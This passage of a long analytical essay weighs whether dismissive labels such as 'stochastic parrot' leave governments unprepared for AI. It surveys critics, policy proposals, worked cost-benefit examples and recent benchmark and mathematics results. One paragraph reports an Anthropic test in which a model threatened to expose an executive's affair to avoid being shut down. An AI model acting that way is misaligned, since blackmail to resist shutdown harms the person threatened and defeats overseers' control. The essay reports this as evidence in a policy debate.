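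The label "AI" can lead people to trust one product because another works well. In *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, Sarah Jaffe's interview with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, Bender says that nobody would trust a spellchecker because their spreadsheet program does arithmetic well. People do make that leap when both products are called "AI". The comparison works for a chess engine and a chatbot, which are separate programs. It works less well for different uses of one LLM, which can translate a letter, write code and summarise a contract, because doing well at one of these tasks is at least weak evidence about the others.

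Bender thinks chatbots make the problem worse because people can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text, which was also the point of the parrot metaphor. Her example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, some of which turned statements into questions, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum assumed that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked excitedly about offering therapy through such programs.

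Bender and Hanna call LLMs "souped-up autocomplete" in the book, but much of their argument is about work. They prefer "automation" to "AI" because it prompts practical questions about what goes into a system and what comes out, how it was evaluated, whose labour went into it, who benefits, and who gets hurt. Workers are high on their list of people who get hurt. They expect companies to sack people with stable jobs, find that the software can't do the work, and then hire people back as freelancers without benefits. Bender gives the example of translators, whose usual work dried up when the excitement over ChatGPT began. Companies instead offered them the job of correcting machine translations, which pays less but isn't correspondingly easier.

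A worker can lose a job to software that does it badly if a manager believes the sales pitch. This is a problem for Bowman's view that most of AI's effects depended on the technology working well.

### How overclaiming leaves people unprepared

The critics argue that when people describe a chatbot as thinking or deciding, listeners trust it more than they should. Hospitals, schools and government departments then use it for jobs it can't do, and when someone gets hurt, people blame the machine instead of those who built or bought it.

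In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, give a painful example of misplaced trust. A mother whose son had become manic and delusional while using ChatGPT asked the chatbot to report what had gone wrong, and it produced long, reflective text about how it had failed him. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that this was not an admission, because an LLM will produce text that resembles an error report whether or not it has access to the cause. Similarly, when X temporarily banned the chatbot Grok, users who asked Grok why got inconsistent answers, and Elon Musk eventually posted that Grok didn't know.

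Politicians make this mistake too. In a video that went viral in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Anthropic's Claude about AI and privacy and nodded gravely at its alarming answers. More than two million people watched it. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders "Interviewed" A Chatbot To Expose AI's Secrets* (2026) objects that the chatbot has no secrets and just agrees with whoever is asking.

The shift of blame is easiest to see in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a government chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, to avoid corruption. In Bender's view, either awarding a tender is purely mechanical, and software can do it, or it takes judgement, and elected officials are avoiding a duty that voters gave them. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise warns that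 presenting an output as the system's "judgement" can dilute accountability. Some experimental evidence supports this. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Petersen and Almor found that people divide the blame for harm differently between an AI system and its creators depending on whether they hear the system described as an agent or an instrument.

Even critics of AI can encourage too much trust in it. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that much AI policy skips the question of whether a product works. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, mostly check whether it meets the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely check whether the software picks good employees, so software that chose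 people by lottery would normally pass.

Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a database of more than 800 incidents. In each case, the harm came from a failure of the technology. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in real conditions, or never did what the sellers claimed. These cases are good evidence that failures are varied and serious, but they can't show how common failures are, because the collection contains nothing else.

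One of these cases involved the British Home Office. In 2014 the BBC programme Panorama found that international students were getting other people to sit their English language exams. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exams, then used voice recognition software to look for cheats in 58,459 UK tests, and classed 97% of them as suspicious (58% "invalid" and 39% "questionable"). The Home Office had nobody with the expertise to check these results and didn't at first ask an outside expert, but it began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests.

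Experts later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, ETS got between about 340 and 10,000 of them wrong. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them won by disproving the cheating allegation.

Appeals are supposed to catch mistakes like these, but misplaced trust can make appeals ineffective too. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its designers had to throw out two-thirds of their records before they started because the data was bad, and the state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered it to disclose it. People could appeal the formula's results, but according to Raji and colleagues, the officials who reviewed the appeals felt that questioning those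 results was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

Both cases are strong examples of institutions relying on systems that fail, but weak evidence for the critics' claim that human-like wording is the reason. Nobody in the Home Office seems to have thought that the software had a mind, and the most human-like thing about it was the word "recognition". Officials trusted a technical result they couldn't check, and might well have done the same with a plain statistical table.

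Raji and colleagues want regulators to use powers they already have. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. This advice has held up better than their forecasts. They called the fear of losing control of AI extremely premature, and thought that people worried about LLMs and misinformation tended to ignore the models' practical limits. A government that shared these views in June 2022 would have been better prepared for a faulty fraud detector than for ChatGPT, which came out five months later. But testing whether a product works can also show that it works better than expected, so the same tests could have helped with both.

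### Replacing the words

The idea of changing the vocabulary is older than today's chatbots. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, and so assumed what they needed to prove. He suggested that they call such a part G0034 instead and see if they could convince anyone that it understood something. In their Tech Policy Press essay *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) apply his complaint to words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating".

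Nanna Inie, a researcher in Copenhagen, also worked with Bender and P. Zukerman on a study published in the journal First Monday in February 2026. Glessmer (2026) explains in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)* that they sorted language that makes AI sound human into eight categories, using scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. The categories include words for thinking and feeling, human roles such as "tutor", and biological metaphors, such as saying that a model "consumes" data. The researchers worry that people who see a chatbot write well will also trust its health advice, and that some groups will be harmed more than others.

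In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) rewrite "ChatGPT assisted students" as "the students used ChatGPT". This is an improvement by most standards, since it makes the students the ones acting and drops the untested claim that ChatGPT helped them. Bender and Inie also replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation". They go further with "AI agent", the usual term for an LLM connected to other software so that it can book flights or buy things. Their replacement is "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly because the acronym is unpleasant. They admit that some of their phrases are clunky, but think it can be good for writers to have to stop and consider what the technology does.

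But a vocabulary like this also makes it hard to report that a system has improved. Bender and Inie want people to stop talking about a system's "capabilities" or saying that it is "good at" something, because this suggests that it has skills. Newspapers still need some way to report that software which could handle only very short coding jobs a few years ago can now handle long ones, because people planning for the effects of that change need to hear about it.

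Their closest answer is to say what a system is "good for". A reporter could write that programmers can now use the software for jobs that would take a person 12 hours, which is clear and includes the improvement. Downes (2026) thinks the difference between "good for" and "good at" is small. He also doubts that human-like wording fools anyone, since people talk the same way about pets, appliances and the weather. If he's right, changing the wording would do little harm or good.

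Asking what a model is "good for" works only when somebody has a purpose, and some of the behaviour people most need to know about serves nobody's purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model wrote a message threatening to expose him. Bender describes this as interactive fiction, in which a string of tokens corresponding roughly to that story came out of Claude. That is accurate, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to connect the model to its real email, where such a threat would reach a real person.

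Bender's more basic reply is that there may be no gain to report. She writes that claims about capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of tests and have no support without a theory of how the system produces its answers. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) apply this argument to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna doubts that the test measures what happens in real work, and Bender points out that the training data may have contained the answers.

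Both doubts are reasonable about any single test, but they don't refute evidence from the companies' own work. In the same episode, Hanna dismisses the claim that leading AI companies use AI to write almost all of their code, and asks for evidence. Anthropic supplied some in October 2026, when it reported in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

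McDermott's rule is a better guide than the replacement vocabulary. A neutral name like G0034 implies nothing about what the program does, so readers can judge that from the evidence. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" already implies part of the answer, and it would be false of any agent that someone had verified.

### Sanders and the choice of dangers

Most of that podcast episode is about a panel that Sanders had hosted the week before, around the end of April 2026, on "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". Sanders warned that humanity could lose control of AI and complained that governments had neither paused its development nor agreed to a treaty like the ones on nuclear weapons. One guest, the AI researcher David Krueger, said he would be surprised if superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, took 20 years. Bender thinks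 it will never happen. Muldowney (2025), *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, had already criticized Sanders in her newsletter, in response to a Guardian op-ed about the same danger.

Bender and Hanna think that people who sell AI and people who fear it both say it is inevitable, coming soon and enormously powerful, and differ only on whether it will solve all our problems or kill us all. On this view, a senator who warns about AI out of fear is helping the industry promote it. That may be true of some warnings, but it doesn't fit Sanders very well, because someone who asks for a pause can't think that AI is inevitable.

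Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University, objects that talk of runaway AI takes responsibility away from the people who build it and profit from it. In debates about nuclear weapons, she says, nobody imagines that the bombs make the decisions. Bender adds that governments in arms treaties make promises about their own actions, whereas an AI treaty would cover what private companies do. Bender's objection is weaker, since governments have agreed to regulate companies before, as they did over ozone-damaging chemicals.

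The critics would rather Sanders prepared for insecure work, the political power of technology companies and the bursting of a financial bubble. Hanna thinks attention to existential risk crowds out such concerns. Her example is SB 1047, a vetoed Californian AI safety bill that she thinks left no room for other policies on discrimination, labour protections and copyright. But Sanders doesn't fit this argument well, because a few weeks before the panel he held a press conference on AI with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Maréchal attended and was impressed.

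LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* also calls on policymakers to protect the economy against a crash, and criticizes Sanders for repeating the industry's talk of a coming AI revolution. A crash is possible, but some of the critics' evidence for one is out of date or doubtful. In the interview with Jaffe, Hanna's most optimistic figure for the industry's revenue was $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Anthropic alone had passed that by May 2026, according to figures Bregman cites. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji rely on the MIT failure rate that Bregman disputes. Hanna could still be right about the bubble, because revenue isn't profit.

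Maréchal says that progressives in Washington often tell her to ally with people who fear superintelligence, because the same policies would help with the dangers that concern each group. She thinks this is impossible because she considers the dangers of superintelligence made up. But people can support a policy for different reasons. EPIC has published a model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which would treat chatbots as products and make developers liable for the harm they cause. Under such a law, a developer would have good reason to worry both about a chatbot that gives useless medical advice and about one that gives effective advice on making a weapon.

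## The case that caution does not depend on how capable AI is

Several writers argue that much of the caution critics ask for, like EPIC's chatbot bill, would be sensible no matter how capable AI turns out to be. If so, "stochastic parrot" could be a poor description of current systems without harming preparedness much, because the people who use the phrase would still be asking for the right protections.

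### Accepting that agents have improved

Eryk Salvaggio, who examined the parrot paper's definition sentence by sentence, is a clear example. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) begins, "AI technology is advancing." He published it six days after Kagan-Kans's essay on the left, partly in answer to it. The article is about agents, which can write a program and keep rewriting it until it works. Developers have made them more dependable by having agents check one another's output. Salvaggio doesn't think critics should deny what many users can see.

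He still accepts the parrot metaphor, and calls a group of these agents a "stochastic flock". Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) describes the phrase as even more baffling than the parrot. His concerns are about what happens once agents work well enough for people to rely on them. An agent might build a household budget calculator for a single man and fix one of its numbers to fit his life. It works perfectly for him, but a single mother who borrows it runs up overdraft fees. A small town might have an agent write a scheduler for rubbish collection, then find that the scheduler depends on a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. If a government uses agents to decide on benefits, errors can build up unseen until a retiree loses a payment. Agents also produce code faster than people can review it.

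These examples are hypothetical, and Salvaggio gives no error rates. He says it is mathematically impossible to rid LLMs of false statements entirely. That would support keeping some review, but not any particular amount, since an error rate that never reaches zero can still fall substantially. His better point is that improvement creates its own danger. An official who has watched a system get 200 cases right has less reason to read the next one carefully. A critic who insists that the system is useless is badly placed to give that warning, because it assumes the system is usually right.

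In *On Flocks*, a later post in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio claims that expert critiques of LLMs "were never dependent on them being useless". This is true of objections to their energy use or to the treatment of the workers who prepare their data, but not of every serious critique. Raji and colleagues' case depends on products that fail, as does Bender and Hanna's warning about layoffs.

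Salvaggio also has a practical reason for dropping the claim that AI is useless. Someone who finds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, useful may still be willing to hear about its environmental harms, and critics waste that opportunity if they try to convince this person that it doesn't work. Bowman made a similar argument about critics losing credibility, and Salvaggio has seen something similar. He defended the parrot metaphor to a room of people in San Francisco who design agents, and came away thinking that people often stop listening once they hear the phrase, though one room of professionals is weak evidence for this.

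Bender criticized the article, writing that she had at first stopped reading at the opening sentence. She asked which systems Salvaggio meant, how he was measuring the advance, and what he thought those systems could do that she and her co-authors denied. He answered that LLMs can produce text, code and images, which sometimes give people what they asked for, and that he meant an advance in the user's experience. He conceded more than he needed to, because he had also told readers in the article to expect "true advances in the models", and his concerns about review become more pressing if those advances are real.

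### The political version

Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaigns for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy admits that many of her colleagues think AI is mostly hype. She says "it doesn't really matter", at least politically, whether they are wrong. AI is already changing society, she argues, so the left needs a programme for dealing with it whether or not AI that matches people at most tasks is close.

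Yet in the same essay she calls the habit of dismissing AI "a real political liability". The case for protecting workers doesn't depend on AI being highly capable, but a campaign for those protections needs voters to feel that AI matters. Bracy thinks people react most strongly when AI affects their children, their relationships or their sense of what it is to be human. A movement that has called the technology unimportant has little to say to them. She thinks conservatives speak to these concerns better, and that the most compelling argument for regulating AI she has heard came from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

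This is an organiser's impression, and she offers no polling to support it. If she is right, a dismissive phrase could weaken support even for measures worth having at any level of capability.

Bracy also describes a conference on "Pro-Human AI" in New Orleans, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its warnings about advanced AI. It brought together religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been hurt or killed after using chatbots. Bracy had never met 97% of the people there, but over two days they agreed on a joint declaration about how society should govern AI. This looks like the beginnings of the alliance with people who fear superintelligence that Maréchal had ruled out, though agreeing on the text of a bill would be a harder test.

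The journalist Brian Merchant thinks the left is doing better on AI than Kagan-Kans suggests. In his reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he cites public support for the 2023 Hollywood strikes, successful local campaigns against data centres, and polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. He also mentions bills such as California's No Robo Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. He wonders whether critics accuse the left of ignorance because they want to change the terms of the debate.

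Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, reports that 41 ballot measures across the country in the midterm elections dealt with data centres, and that voters in all but one chose to halt, suspend or ban them. Those voters did not have to decide whether an LLM understands anything, because a data centre takes up the same land and uses the same electricity however capable the chatbot running in it is.

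But of the evidence in Merchant's favour, only the labour contracts and state laws count as preparation, and they are less common than public worry. A data-centre ban in one Florida town doesn't count, because a company can still build in the next state.

Merchant's more original argument comes from the history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 1800s. In a podcast, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he explains that a skilled worker at the time knitted a stocking in one piece. Factory owners then took up the wide frame, which was adapted from an older machine and made flat pieces of cloth for less skilled workers to stitch together. These stockings were quick to make but wore out sooner because the seams came apart. The owners ignored laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set quality standards, and they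 undercut a skilled trade with a cruder machine.

Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers about AI, a group he admits is self-selecting. He sees the same thing happening to illustrators. Many of them used to pay the rent by making pictures for companies' internal presentations, but clients will now accept something 60% or 70% as good. He says managers can also use the threat of AI to discourage people from asking for a raise. He accepts that AI can write decent routine code, although people still need to check it.

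The history shows that weak technology can seriously harm workers, but not that stronger technology would do no more harm. Jon Bateman, the podcast's host, points out that if companies are mainly using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology fails, the problem will probably end on its own fairly quickly. Merchant himself says that in ten years AI could be fundamental to the average office or fairly peripheral. A union contract is about equally valuable either way, but a state deciding how much money to put into unemployment insurance has to guess which outcome is more likely.

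In September, after an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Merchant (2026) wrote in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* that this won't happen but that the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. So he and Bracy both think that people's beliefs about AI's power affect how hard they will push for rules, even if the case for those rules doesn't depend on how powerful AI is.

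### Resilience under uncertainty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have worked out this position in the most detail. They were already known for their book *AI Snake Oil* when the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect AI to take decades too, even if its capabilities keep growing quickly.

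Like "stochastic parrot", the title "AI as Normal Technology" has been misinterpreted, as a reviewer for the legal scholarship site Jotwell predicted. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter of the same name that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange because the essay never said that progress would stall, and they asked readers not to take them for AI sceptics because of the title.

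On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the problem that defences against one possible future can make another worse. Letting only a few companies build powerful AI might help governments contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download would spread power, but it might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think officials can choose between these policies by estimating how likely each future is. Insurers can price car policies because there have been millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

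So they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions were wrong. They call the general strategy resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies. These three include support for a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They would pursue the fourth group more cautiously because it includes open releases of models, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

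There is good evidence that some of these measures don't depend on a forecast. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. The two sides agree on independent audits, whistleblower protections, more expertise in government, and keeping current AI from controlling critical systems by itself. But they also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Someone who thinks AI is "spicy autocomplete" doesn't share that premise and may see no reason to pay for a government office to track it.

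Narayanan and Kapoor have since become less comfortable about how ready governments are. Narayanan's slides for a talk about the original paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe preparations for catastrophic risks as "on track". But in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Kapoor call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and say the federal government has taken no concrete action even on some measures that both camps support. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not their view of safety. They note that an attacker, unlike a hospital or a law firm, can start using AI without slow organisational change. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic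 biology. They oppose heavier restrictions on AI companies, partly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

They have also become more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences.

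The *AI 2027* team sees that break as the main issue. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, ending with models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. Thompson similarly thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about how normal AI is. If so, policies that everyone can accept will not settle those disputes.

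Sceptics also object to calling AI "normal technology". In her November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) says that AI is a major societal problem whether or not it "works", which is close to Bracy's view. But Watters thinks the word "normal" makes the spread of AI sound like progress that nobody can refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor want useful AI to spread through the economy, while Watters wants people to remember that they can turn it down. People who agree that caution doesn't depend on capability can therefore still disagree about what to be cautious about.

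### The argument in numbers

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems already in use harm people, either through errors or through what their owners do with them.
2. Some measures would prevent more of this harm than they cost.
3. Those measures would still be worth their cost if AI turned out to be much more capable, or much less capable, than people think.
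4. So there is good reason to adopt them now, without first settling how capable AI is.

An inexact phrase does not weaken this argument, because none of the premises relies on it. The argument's weak point is the claim that the measures are worth having regardless of how capable AI is, which is true of only some measures.

In an example with invented figures, an office uses software to decide 10,000 benefit claims a year. Each wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm. The office could set up an appeals desk that costs $200,000 a year and catches half of the wrongful denials in time to prevent the harm.

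Someone who thinks well of the software might expect it to deny 2% of claims wrongly, or 200 claims. The desk would catch 100 of these errors and prevent $500,000 of harm. Someone who thinks the software is a glorified autocomplete might expect it to deny 5% wrongly, or 500 claims. The desk would then catch 250 errors and prevent $1.25 million of harm. Both should pay for the desk, and the person with the lower opinion of the software has more reason to.

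However, the desk is worth its cost only if the software makes enough errors. It breaks even when the software wrongly denies 0.8% of claims, because the desk then catches 40 errors and prevents $200,000 of harm. If the software became much more accurate than that, the office would need another reason to keep the desk, such as a belief that people have a right to a human answer. The office can work out whether the desk is worth its cost without settling what AI in general can do, because the answer depends on the software's reliability at one job, which staff can measure by rechecking a few hundred decisions.

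Suppose a government considers a programme to defend water and power companies against advanced attacks by AI. The programme costs $10 million. It prevents $100 million of harm if AI can carry out such attacks, and none otherwise. The expected benefit is $100 million multiplied by the probability that AI can carry them out, so the programme is worth its cost only if that probability is above 10%.

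A minister who puts the probability at 30% expects $30 million of benefit and approves the programme. After repeatedly hearing that AI is only a stochastic parrot, the minister lowers the estimate to 5%. The expected benefit falls to $5 million, half the programme's $10 million cost, so the minister cancels it. If 30% was right, cancelling gives up an expected net gain of $20 million. The lower estimate would not weaken the case for the appeals desk, and might slightly strengthen it.

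So the position defended by Salvaggio and the others is strong for measures against failures that are already happening, but much weaker for measures that are valuable only if AI is very capable. Even for those measures, a dismissive phrase matters only if it moves someone's estimate across the threshold. A minister whose estimate fell from 60% to 35% would still approve the programme. If the attacks could do $1 billion of harm, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the minister whose estimate was 5% would approve it too.

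Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the minister's percentages because they think nobody has good grounds for such numbers. They are probably right that choosing between 5% and 30% would be mostly guesswork. But a government that declines to guess must still decide whether to fund the programme, and not funding it has the same result as guessing a number below 10%.

Their better answer is to change the programme. Suppose it also prevents $8 million of harm from ordinary human hackers, perhaps because it pays water companies to install overdue patches. The AI threat then has to justify only $2 million of the cost, and the threshold drops from 10% to 2%. A minister who put the probability at 5% would now approve it. If the programme prevented $10 million or more of ordinary harm, it would be worth having even if AI could not carry out advanced attacks. That would make it a "no regret" policy,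 which is a good reason to design defences that work against several threats at once.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues against waiting until AI's abilities are obvious, because governments need years to build the institutions that could govern very powerful AI. The paper assumes, without argument, that there is a real possibility of AI as important as the industrial revolution within ten years. A reader convinced by the popular dismissive descriptions of AI would reject that assumption, and the argument with it, even if the point about timing is sound.

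### Five real policies

The case for the No Robo Bosses Act, like the case for the appeals desk, does not depend on how capable AI is. A worker whom software has selected for dismissal benefits from a human decision-maker whether the software is crude or sophisticated. The same is true of the ballot measures against data centres, because voters were deciding about land, electricity and the power of technology companies. At first sight, the same seems true of the duty to report serious AI incidents under the European Union's AI Act, since a regulator can learn from a failure without knowing how capable the system was.

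The case for American export controls on advanced chips, like the case for the defence programme, depends on how capable AI is. There is very little reason to keep these chips from a rival unless they can produce something more powerful than better autocomplete. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find and repair flaws in their software. This too is worthwhile only if the model is good at finding them.

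Most of these policies fall into both groups to some extent. The incident reports required by the AI Act could cover a clumsy system that fails at its job or a capable one that breaks into someone else's system. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that limits on the duty could let serious cases go unreported, citing a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as one example. A regulator who expected only clumsy failures might write the rules too narrowly to cover a breach like that. Project Glasswing would be useful even if AI were less capable, because repairing a flaw also keeps out human intruders.

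The harm a policy does can depend on how capable AI is, even when its benefits don't. A ban on data centres saves a town the same amount of electricity whatever AI can do, but if AI could greatly speed up medical research, enough of these bans would delay treatments for people far from the town. A voter who thinks chatbots are useless will not take that delay into account.

Policies differ in how much of their value would remain if AI turned out to be weak. The No Robo Bosses Act would keep nearly all of its value. Screening synthetic biology orders would keep a fair amount, since some people might try to make a dangerous virus without AI. Chip controls would keep almost none. Supporters of the first two can therefore win over a sceptic without changing their opinion of AI, but supporters of chip controls have to argue about what AI can do.

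## How accurate the descriptions are for current systems

Calling an LLM a "stochastic parrot" can be a claim about mechanism (it produces text by predicting words), about meaning (its words refer to nothing), or about performance (it can't do a given task). People often defend the phrase by pointing to the mechanism, which nobody disputes, and then use it as if they had shown that the LLM can't do the task.

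### Why a predictor can still translate

Suppose a program is translating the German sentence "Er setzte sich auf die Bank" into English. "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution. The program has written "He sat down on the" and now gives every possible next word a probability. In its training text, when someone sits down on a "Bank", the word is nearly always translated as "bench", so "bench" gets perhaps 97%. The program writes "bench", which is correct.

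The claim about mechanism is true here, because the program only predicted a word. The claim about meaning may also be true, because on Bender and Koller's definition, a program trained only on text has nothing outside language to connect the word "bench" to. But the translation is still correct, which was Bowman's point about translation programs. Finding out whether the program translates well in general requires comparing many of its translations with good ones. Access to meaning doesn't guarantee a good translation, since many people understand two languages well but translate badly.

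To support a conclusion about performance, the argument about meaning needs the further premise that only a system with access to meaning can do the task. Bender and Koller gave a reason to believe this about some tasks. In their thought experiment, an octopus could manage small talk but not a request for help with a bear, because the request was new to it. This prediction is sensible, but tests can show it to be wrong.

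The word "predictor" also leaves out much of the AI systems people now use. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers connect LLMs to databases, search engines and other tools, and feed the results back into the next prediction. One such system, GeneGPT, linked an OpenAI model to genetic databases. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on a genomics test, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

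The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation running ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two setups. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. No one could have guessed either score just from knowing that Astra predicts tokens.

### Problems with no answer to copy

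Mathematics is a good test of the claim about performance because the problems can be new and the answers are easy to mark. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI. Each spent some weeks on a piece of research, then turned the result into a question that a computer can mark. When Epoch published this tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

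The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. These changes can't explain the rise, because at the launch AI models had solved only three problems between them, so they had failed on at least 28 of the 31 that needed no correction. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that AI systems used to find numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own.

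An open problem is an even better test of the idea that LLMs repeat their training text, because the text can't contain an answer that nobody has found. In July 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 50 years. The conjecture is that if a network stays in one piece when any single link is cut, one can always choose a set of loops that covers every link exactly twice. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calls the proof surprisingly short in Howlett (2026), *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

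In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old statement about the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, and all the steps were valid.

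The same month, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls "the two big open problems in optimization". One concerns how many edges someone must walk along to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. The solution shows that no polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions always bounds this number. The other solution is a new kind of fast algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for getting the best result within fixed limits. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes of major AI-driven results "in all areas of mathematics", many of them on questions he had posed or studied himself.

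These systems don't solve every problem. FrontierMath now includes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, each of which requires a complete, computer-checkable proof. As of September, Astra had solved two. But anyone who took "stochastic parrot" to mean that LLMs can't do hard, original work is now mistaken.

### "Just by chance"

Bender made a strong version of the performance claim in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. She said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to shaking a Magic 8 Ball. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* also quotes her as saying "paper mache of good data is still paper mache" about systems that look up documents before they answer.

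Read literally, the Magic 8 Ball remark is wrong. The toy has 20 stock answers, and nobody completes 17 million lines of proof by luck. A more charitable reading is that an LLM doesn't aim at the truth but produces likely text, which is often true. That was a reasonable description of models trained only on web pages, but it doesn't fit models that developers have also trained on problems with checkable answers. It still partly applies where there is no answer to check, such as advice about a marriage, because training there can reward only what human raters liked, which may not be good advice.

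The remark about papier-mâché is also hard to defend. Lin cites a test in which GPT-4's factual accuracy rose by between 32.6% and 49% when it could look things up. In another test, a system that finds and summarises scientific papers was right in 85.2% of the answers it gave. Experts with PhD-level knowledge scored 73.8%, and they could use the whole internet and take up to a week for each set of questions.

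Bender's better point in the same lecture was that a search engine sends people to a source whose reliability they can judge, while an LLM's answer has no identifiable source. This would be a problem even if the answers were nearly always right, because readers couldn't tell which were wrong. Systems that cite the documents they use partly solve this problem, if people open the documents.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

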